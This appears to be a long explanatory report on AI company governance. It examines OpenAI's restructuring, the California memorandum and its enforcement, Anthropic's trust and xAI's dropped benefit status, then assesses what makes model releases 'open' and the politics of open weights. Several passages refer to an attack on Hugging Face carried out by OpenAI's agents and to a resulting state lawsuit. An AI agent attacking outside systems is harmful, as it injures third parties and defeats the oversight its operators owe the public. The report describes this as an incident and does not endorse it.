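In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not keep the company running without the staff and an investor who wanted him back.

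OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, carried out a separate one. In May 2025, after pressure from both, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. The restructuring that closed in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion.

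In its letter, OpenAI defended these structural changes as a way to pursue its mission while competing with for-profit rivals. This argument has some merit, since a charity that cannot afford computing power will have little influence over how frontier AI develops. But it has no obvious limit, and because competition is still intense, the same reasoning could justify removing the remaining restraints.

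### The California memorandum

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. California's commitments are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI's nonprofit, and most match Delaware's. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents them as concessions from a year and a half of investigation and negotiation. The important commitments are listed below, with the limits in their wording.

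| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and must approve a change of mission, a sale of the company or most new voting shares | Lasts only while the nonprofit holds Class N stock, which its own board may give up |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | No definition of "safety and security" |
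| 9 and 11 | The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | A separate contract contains the details |
| 10 and 14 | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director sit only on the nonprofit's board | Everyone else may sit on both boards |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's board decides who is independent |
| 17 | The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No fixed date and no list of contents |
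| 18 | Senior staff meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and nonprofit directors are available twice a year | "Timely information", but no list of documents |
| 19 | The office gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, mission, Class N rights or headquarters | Notice only, with no veto |

OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company's board through a class of shares called Class N stock, which is separate from its financial stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26 per cent stake and still choose the directors. Zuckerberg, by contrast, would lose control of Meta if he sold enough of his shares. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes in its *November update* that only the nonprofit can appoint directors,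 but it is not the only one that can remove them. Other shareholders might therefore remove a director they disliked, although the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

The mission-only rule in clause 8 is much stricter than ordinary PBC law. Directors deciding whether to spend three more months on safeguards would have to ignore the $500 million in lost sales. They might avoid the rule by treating the launch date as a commercial matter, since neither the memorandum nor, according to Bracy, the company's articles define a safety issue. They could also defend a quick release on mission grounds by arguing that people need the benefits soon or that a less careful rival will otherwise launch first. Anyone judging such a decision would want to see the board's written reasons, because they could not tell from the outcome alone whether money influenced it.

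The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power, because it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, Altman was one of its members. The memorandum makes it a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director of the company. The contract that gives the committee its "effective approval right" goes to the Attorney General but is not public.

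The overlap between the two boards weakens every clause that depends on the nonprofit's consent, because nearly the same people would make the company's proposals and approve them for the nonprofit. The 21 days' notice to the Attorney General is meant to compensate for this. For example, the Attorney General can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study a proposed sale, but would then have to persuade OpenAI or a court to stop it.

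Disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no fixed penalty for a breach. The Attorney General's main protections are that the promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given accurate information, and that the office reserved all its other rights. Members of the public are not parties, so when a coalition of campaign groups thought the agreement was failing, it could only ask Bonta to "revisit" it, as a press release from the Economic Security Project shows.

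California also has a financial interest in AI companies. The memorandum opens by describing the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings, and clause 1 keeps the company's headquarters in the state. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August estimate that California had attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. An attorney general might hesitate to antagonise such companies, although Bonta did sue OpenAI.

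### A year under the agreement

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a press statement. But the committee can require a delay, and Kolter described only requests that management accepted. The dates, the models involved and what happens when management refuses are still unknown.

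Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each of the 20 commitments in September. It rated five as met, so by the critics' own count, outsiders could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. It rated three as potentially breached and gave four others verdicts such as "to be determined". It rated the remaining eight "presumed compliant", which mostly meant that outsiders could see no sign of a breach. These eight included the meetings with the Attorney General and the committee's approval right.

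The coalition was most worried about staff. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the review found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grant-making, and had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". His testimony is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that gives the nonprofit final authority over safety. Clause 13 requires the company to supply the nonprofit with people and resources free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee might therefore get help from the company's staff, but it would then be relying on employees of the business it oversees. It is also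 not publicly known whether the committee heard of the warning signs before the Hugging Face incident.

Three of the review's five signatories work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which is suing OpenAI over that incident, so they have a reason to read the evidence harshly. But they also credited OpenAI where the record supported it, including for Kolter's delays.

One of their complaints is now out of date. In early September 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had only one director, Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board, and it had until late October to appoint a second. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing models. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as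 a non-voting observer. A campaign coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

The appointment also changed the views represented on the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who thinks that is more likely to press for a delay than one who runs a corporate customer. Two directors out of 11 cannot outvote the rest of the board, but they may have more influence on a small committee that can halt a release on its own. Christiano asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which for the committee would mean publishing when it intervened and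 why.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's first annual report is late. Not For Private Gain had found no report by September, and there was still no sign of one in early December, though that does not prove none exists. Counting from the restructuring, OpenAI should have published it by 28 October. OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" lets it report on a calendar year and publish afterwards. If so, it could settle the matter by announcing a publication date.

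OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission summary in its tax filings may be a clue to the company's priorities, but it did not reduce the directors' duties. Gioino (2026) reported the change in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, and *OpenAI Report Card* counts it against the company. But the memorandum protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

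The directors' outside interests deserve more attention than the missing word. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Such stakes are not misconduct in themselves, and a company may have good reasons to buy from a firm its directors know well. To judge the contract, a reader would need to know whether the three shareholders stayed out of the decision, who approved the price and what alternatives OpenAI considered. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

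Clause 15 does not settle whether the directors are independent. Altman is the only director who also works for the company, so every other director counts as independent under a narrow definition. But Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors then on the nonprofit's board as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Taylor, whose own company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. The company's board decides whether such ties affect a director's independence.

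### Attempts to enforce the mission in court

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years. He later sued, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose of those gifts by becoming a profit-seeking business. *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) mentions that Musk lost. His claim failed because he had sued too late.

Musk's charitable-trust claim against OpenAI failed because he brought it too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had honoured its charitable duties. Legal time limits protect defendants from having to answer old claims after memories have faded and records have gone. Musk's delay would not generally prevent an attorney general, who was not a party to the case, from raising similar questions.

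The trial was still useful to outsiders because it put OpenAI's directors under oath. It produced testimony from Kolter and Taylor, and documents about directors' investments. Even a failed lawsuit can produce better information than years of voluntary reporting, but only someone with Musk's money is likely to pay for one for that reason.

California has more lasting powers. Bracy reports that by 22 July 2026 Attorney General Bonta's office had confirmed to campaigners that it was investigating OpenAI. The office's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names the charitable foundation as a defendant alongside the company. But the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Those laws apply to businesses generally, so Bonta could have used them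 against a developer that had never promised a public benefit.

The complaint also casts doubt on the memorandum's information rights. Clause 18 promises regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with the office. If the state is right, a year of scheduled meetings did not give Bonta a full list of the incidents, and the subpoenas have so far not produced one either. A right to specific records, such as every report to the Safety and Security Committee, would be easier to enforce than a general promise of information.

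The state's lawyers also used the words of Christiano, the foundation's new director. Their complaint warns of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and attributes the words to current and former OpenAI employees. The full sentence matches one in Christiano's statement.

### Reading the foundation's grant figures

Critics sometimes judge the OpenAI Foundation by how much it gives away. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of the roughly $167 billion it held at the end of the year. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year, which on $167 billion would be $8.35 billion.

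The comparison's arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor way to judge the foundation's payouts in 2025. The foundation received its shares only at the end of October, about nine weeks before the year-end figure. It is not legally a private foundation, so the 5 per cent rule does not apply to it. Even a private foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to pay out what it owed for 2025.

Shares in an unlisted company are also hard to turn into cash. The $167 billion value of the foundation's shares is an estimate based on what investors might pay, and the foundation would have to find buyers. In autumn 2026 OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally wanted from investors, according to Mint. If the foundation had tried to sell $8 billion of shares at the same time, it would have competed with the company for the same money and probably pushed the price down. Losing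 control would not be a reason to keep the shares, however, because the foundation's control comes from separate Class N stock.

It is fairer to judge the foundation's spending over several years, especially after a listing makes its shares easier to sell. In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 24 times its 2025 grants. If the investors in that month's funding round all bought new shares, the foundation's stake was worth roughly $190 billion, and $1 billion was only about 0.5 per cent of that. Not For Private Gain finds this slow because Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines that as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The foundation could reply that much of the money would be wasted if it gave out billions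 before it had experienced staff, and the review praised some of the people it had hired.

It also matters whether the grants pay for something new. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their ordinary corporate budgets. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid as its rivals did, the foundation's grant saved the company money and added little to the public benefit. A large payout could therefore make the foundation look better than it is, just as a small one in its first months can make it look worse. The size of the payouts doesn't show whether the foundation oversees the company's safety decisions.

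### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tries to protect its mission through a trust rather than a charity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and that number rises in stages to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he took the government job and then the seat at OpenAI.

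Anthropic separates the people who choose the directors from the directors themselves more cleanly than OpenAI, where nine people hold both roles. But Anthropic's trust is less protected from change. Under the arrangement Anthropic described, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. At OpenAI, a change that damages the Class N rights needs the nonprofit's approval, and the Attorney General gets notice of it.

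Anthropic's override has a reasonable purpose. Trustees can make mistakes, and after OpenAI's crisis in 2023 investors had good reason to want a way to overrule a small group that endangered the whole company. But investors may be most eager to use the override when the trustees are blocking a large profit, which is also when the trust is supposed to matter.

The trust has used its power to choose directors, and in 2025 it chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Using the power is better than only holding it, but an appointment is weak evidence of how a director would vote if management wanted to release a risky model. OpenAI's committee has the better record here because Kolter testified to actual delays.

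Anthropic's planned stock-market listing makes its arrangements easier to check. The company filed a prospectus for the listing in October 2026, according to Mint. Investors can sue over serious misstatements in a prospectus, so it is a safer source than a company's blog. The terms that matter most are the size of the supermajority needed to change the trust and whose votes count towards it. Suppose that the threshold is 75 per cent of the votes. Founders and early investors who keep 80 per cent after the listing could remove the trust's powers without any new shareholder's support, but they would need that support if they kept only 60 per cent.

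If Anthropic listed its shares, the $2 million threshold for lawsuits would also apply, as it would at OpenAI. But Anthropic has no parent charity, so no attorney general has the supervisory role that those of California and Delaware have over OpenAI's nonprofit. State officials could still act under consumer or nuisance law, but enforcing the mission would mostly be up to trustees and shareholders.

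### How xAI dropped its benefit status

A company can also stop being a benefit corporation. Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as that state's version of a PBC, with a stated purpose of benefiting society. It had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change attracted no public attention until August 2025. xAI has since become part of SpaceX.

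Dropping the status removed a legal reason for xAI's directors to put safety ahead of profit, though Musk's control meant that other shareholders had little chance of enforcing the public-benefit duty anyway. The case also shows how easily an owner with enough votes can end a company's PBC status. Since 2020, a Delaware PBC can normally become an ordinary company by the same majority vote as for other changes to its certificate, unless its own documents set a stricter requirement. OpenAI Group would need the nonprofit's written approval to change its public-benefit article, and California would get 21 days' notice of any change to the mission.

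State company registers hold the filings that create or end benefit status, and anyone can ask for them. During those 15 months, a person who relied on press descriptions of xAI would have been mistaken about its legal duties, and could have corrected the mistake by looking up its current filing in Nevada.

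## Checking a claim that an AI system is open

Publishing a model is harder to undo than adopting a benefit clause, which a company's owners can change, because the company cannot recall files that others have already copied. Developers who publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, often call the model "open" or "open source", which earns them goodwill and sometimes lighter legal duties. A few release nearly everything another team would need to rebuild the model. Most release only the finished model, sometimes on terms that bar their strongest rivals from using it. Critics call it open-washing when a company gains the reputation or legal benefits of openness while withholding what outsiders need to inspect the model, reproduce it or compete with the company.

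### Four freedoms and a file of numbers

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and then convert it into a file that a computer runs. An open-source licence gives everyone the source code and permission to use it for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Having the source code makes all four possible. For example, someone outside the project who dislikes one function can find it, rewrite it and share the result.

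A model's weights support some of these freedoms much better than others. Anyone with the hardware can run the model and, if the licence allows, pass it on. Users can partly modify it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new examples. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that fine-tuning can take a few hours on one powerful chip, but that without the training data an organisation cannot identify the model's sources, check them for bias or judge whether they infringe copyright.

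Suppose a hospital finds that a downloaded model confuses two drug names in Portuguese. The hospital's engineers can measure the error and fine-tune the model on corrected examples. But without the training data, they cannot tell whether the mistake came from a few bad web pages or millions, so they do not know what else the model learned from those pages.

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. To meet it, a developer has to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. The developer also has to release the weights, the code, and "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but does not have to release all the data.

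That compromise is still contentious. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. Some people argue that training data is equivalent to source code, since the weights encode its statistical patterns. Others reply that privacy, licensing and consent often rule out publishing the data. A model trained on patient records, for example, could never qualify as open if the definition required every record. But a description of the data is hard to verify without the data itself, so outsiders have to trust the developer on the point they most want to check.

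The dispute has made little practical difference for the leading models. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 survey, and none supplied even the information that the definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In its comparison of benchmarks, the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) uses a much looser standard, calling a model "fully open" if it has a recognised open-source licence, whatever the developer did with the data. People can therefore agree on the facts about a release and still disagree about whether to call it open.

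### Scoring the parts separately

Scoring six parts of a release is more useful than arguing about whether to call it open. In the table below, 0 means the developer withholds the part, 1 means it provides the part incompletely or with conditions, and 2 means anyone can obtain and use it. The evidence should come from the files and the licence rather than the launch announcement.

| Part | Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |
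|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2: downloadable | 2: downloadable | 2: downloadable |
| Code | 1: code to run and adapt the model | 1: code to run it, and parts of the training infrastructure | 2: training and evaluation code |
| Training data | 0: withheld | 0: withheld | 2: published |
| Documentation | 1: long technical paper, data only in outline | 1: technical report and data-collection methods | 2: data, training and evaluation methods |
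| Licence | 1: Meta's own, with exclusions | 1: Moonshot's own, with exclusions | 2: standard open-source licence |
| Future versions | 0: Meta decides | 0: Moonshot decides | 1: the institute decides, but others can repeat its work |

Moonshot, a Beijing startup, published K3's weights, a technical report and some of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot explained how it collected the training data but did not release it, so nobody else could reproduce the model from scratch. OLMo comes from a nonprofit research institute that aims partly to let other scientists repeat its experiments.

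Llama and Kimi total 5 points each and OLMo 11, but Llama's and Kimi's restrictive licences differ in a way the totals don't show. Under Meta's licence, a company needs permission, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the Llama version came out. A company with 600 million users at that time could keep using Llama 3.1 after passing 700 million, but would need permission for the next version. The clause therefore restricts a handful of Meta's largest rivals and almost no one else.

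The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million, from any source, over any 12 months. A cloud company that earns $50 million from data storage and expects $100,000 from K3 would need Moonshot's consent, while a far larger bank could run the model internally for free. According to Interconnected, a technology newsletter, almost every cloud platform that resells models is already over the limit.

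Only Meta's release is a good example of open-washing. Meta promoted Llama 2, which had the same user limit, as open source. Smith and colleagues note that neither the Open Source Initiative nor the EU recognises it as such, and OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) calls it "never open source". Moonshot withholds about as much and places a tighter limit on hosts, but a restrictive licence doesn't mislead anyone if it is labelled accurately. In a comparison of the licences of K3 and its predecessor, the programmer Simon Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source" (Willison, 2026).

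A high score can also mislead, because it shows what outsiders may do with a system but reveals little about whether they can afford to do it or would want to. K3 gets full marks for its weights, but the file is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's report lists a set-up with 64 or more specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. OLMo runs on far less powerful machines and anyone can study it, but Smith and colleagues observe that fully open research projects attract less attention and use than big companies' models.

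### The European exemption

In the EU, developers have a legal incentive to call their models open. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the models. It waives this duty if the developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

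Models with "systemic risk" do not qualify. The Act presumes that risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An outsider can estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (small chunks of text) in the training data, then multiplying the result by six. The Llama 3.1 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The smallest has 8 billion parameters, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, well under the threshold. The largest has 405 billion parameters, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than three times the threshold.

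The small model still fails because of its licence. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence is incompatible with the exemption if it sets limits based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence. Moonshot's clause for hosts appears to fail for the same reason, while OLMo should pass.

Meta could bring its small model within the exemption by changing only the licence, without publishing any of the training data. The Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative does, so a developer can gain a legal benefit from openness while keeping secret how it made the model. There is a reasonable argument for the weaker requirement, since a university team has no compliance department and a full data requirement would leave very few models to exempt. The benefit is also modest, because the exemption removes paperwork but leaves the copyright duties in place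 and does not apply to the most capable models.

### Why companies give models away

Training a large model is expensive, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk argues that open weights are a tactic for companies that make their money elsewhere.

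A chipmaker can gain from giving away an AI model because customers then have more to spend on computing. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on AI, with $60 going to a model developer and $40 to computing. If a free model works equally well, the customer can spend all $100 on computing. A Letter a Day, a newsletter on business strategy, gives this explanation for Nvidia's investment in open-weight research, which it puts at $26 billion. Google and Alibaba can use free models to attract customers to their cloud services, and IBM sells consulting related to its own free models.

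Free models also make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to Llama 3.1 and to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose releases forced others to cut prices. Better chips and methods must also explain some of it, and Mozilla may overstate the share due to open models because it campaigns for them.

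Outsiders supply free labour to open software projects. Meta created PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers use to build models, and thousands of people have since fixed its faults and added features that Meta's own engineers use. Meta's new recruits arrive already trained on it. Meta handed PyTorch to an independent foundation in 2022, which limits its formal control, but it still benefits because the industry works the way Meta does.

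A popular model family can become a standard in the same way. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, cites a count of more than 151,000 projects derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, 4.7 times as many as from Llama. For someone who has built software and tests around one Qwen model, the next Qwen model is usually the easiest to adopt.

### The argument that openness leaves power where it was

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker make the best-known case against treating openness as a remedy for concentration. They accept that the most open systems have real benefits, since outsiders can examine, reuse and build on them. But a company that wants to train a competing model still needs data, workers to prepare it and enormous computing power, and it needs more computing power to serve many customers. A handful of companies control most of that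 supply, so the newcomer may end up renting from the firms it hoped to challenge and improving their tools for free.

They also describe how a large developer can resist scrutiny of its own conduct when lawmakers consider new rules, by presenting itself as the defender of students, startups and scientists who rely on open models. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) conclude in the later version of the argument, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power, and that talk of openness often makes it worse.

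Some usage figures fit their account. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that about 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. It also reports that open models handle 20 per cent of usage but earn only 4 per cent of revenue. On those figures, closed models earn about six times as much per token as open ones, and most of the money goes to their developers.

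The same figures are good news for customers, who paid far less. They also probably understate the use of open models. The revenue data covers May to September 2025 and comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hosted models, so it would miss anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Market power usually means the ability to profit by raising prices, so many downloads of a few free models do not show it. The argument is stronger when it concerns control of the next version, and Android is a better test of that than download counts.

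### Android

Google released the core code of Android, its smartphone operating system, under a permissive open-source licence in 2008. Any manufacturer could build a phone on it without paying. But buyers also expected Google's app store, Play, which was never part of the open code. Play accounted for more than 90 per cent of app downloads on Android devices outside China, according to the European Commission's 2018 decision against Google. To obtain Play, a manufacturer had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser, which brought Google advertising revenue. The manufacturer also had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.

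Suppose a manufacturer sold 20 million phones with Google's apps and wanted to try selling 100,000 with a rival version of Android. The code's licence allowed this, but under its contract with Google the manufacturer could lose access to Play on all 20 million. The European Commission found that this restriction had kept manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's version, Fire OS. It fined Google €4.34 billion, and in 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. In 2025 Google moved the remaining public work on Android in-house, so outsiders see new code only when Google releases it.

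In 2019, US sanctions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new phones made by the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei could keep using Android's open code, so it did not lose its operating system overnight, but the code could not replace Google's app store. Huawei kept a large business in China, where people did not use Google Play anyway, while its sales elsewhere collapsed.

Someone checking an AI release can look for an equivalent of the app store, such as a hosted service, a cloud contract or a set of tools that customers expect and only the developer can supply. Moonshot's licence contains nothing like Google's ban on rival versions, and a downloaded model is more useful by itself than a phone without apps. The Google precedent is a reason to check the contracts around an open product, but it doesn't prove that every open product works this way.

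### What a downloaded copy changes

Defenders of open weights can accept most of what Widder and colleagues say about computing power and still argue that releasing a model shifts power in a lasting way. Even if the developer refuses to publish the next version, it cannot switch off the copies people already have.

Whether a model is open matters to customers because they can lose access to a closed one. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after a dispute about a security flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Businesses that relied on the models had no copy to fall back on. Closed developers also routinely retire old models, and everyone who built on them has to move.

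When Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, a commercial model's safeguards blocked its request for help, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same model, neither of which a hosted service guarantees.

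Open models also limit how long a leader can have a capability to itself. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka of each open model with the first closed one to reach the same score. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

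Those estimates of the gap may be too low, because developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. But even a ten-month monopoly is short compared with Android's, and many customers do not need the newest model.

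Market shares also shifted. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5 per cent of business usage on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the summer of 2026, which is evidence against the view that openness changes nothing. Foster (2025) anticipated something similar in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*. He is critical of the leading firms' power, but argues that they release models as part of a contest for global leadership. He also argues that other firms can learn and catch up from partly open releases, even when those releases don't deserve to be called open.

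Open developers may still depend on closed ones to catch up. In September 2026 three US security agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a practice known as distillation. Mozilla's report describes the claim as "asserted, and unshown". If the claim is true, closed developers could slow some of the open models' progress by stopping the copying, and the four-month gap is a poor guide to what open developers can do independently.

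K3's price is another reason for caution. If many companies could host the same model freely, competition should push the price towards the cost of running it. Willison found seven hosts on OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. They may have been paying Moonshot under the licence, or such a large model may have cost that much to run. The hosts' agreements with Moonshot would show whether they were paying it.

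### Who signed the July letter

In late July 2026, days after K3's launch, White House officials raised the possibility of banning US companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that nobody can control weights after release, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

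Most of the first signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips on which free models run, Microsoft and Dell sell computing, and startups want an alternative to expensive closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, though Meta was keeping its own best model, Muse Spark, closed at the time.

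OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days. OpenAI's signature was a surprise, because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had appeared two days before the letter. But the letter doesn't commit anyone to release anything, so OpenAI, which began with a promise to share its research, could support other people's open weights while selling access to its own closed models.

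Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse. In a statement on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that they help competition, at least for some uses, but rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears, for example, that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

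Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Central's *Cui Bono* points out that these measures match Anthropic's commercial interests. Chip controls and limits on distillation would hurt the Chinese companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has charged more broadly that safety scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. But Amodei opposed a ban on Anthropic's cheapest competitors, the measure that would have protected the company most directly.

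Nearly everyone involved had money at stake, so knowing their motives doesn't help much in judging who is right. They disagree mainly about whether open access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ by field. Hugging Face's experience supports the signatories on cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model within hours. In biology, attackers could well gain more. Amodei's suggestion that tests before release should decide is reasonable in principle, but tests that only a rich company can afford would keep small developers out. He accepts an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities, so the effect on small developers depends largely on where lawmakers set the threshold.

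Moonshot has since acted on part of the concern by removing hacking-related material from the training of K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, but it still outperformed its predecessor. The decision also shows how much power a developer has before release, because everyone who uses the model inherits the developer's choice of what to leave out.

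### Flagships that stayed closed

A company's record is the best evidence of how it will use its control over future versions, and Meta's has been erratic. It released Llama's weights for years but never released those of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. In spring 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model "not suitable for open sourcing", a phrase RedMonk quotes. Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI model runs entirely offline* reports that in August Meta offered Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model trained on Spark's output, under a standard open-source licence.

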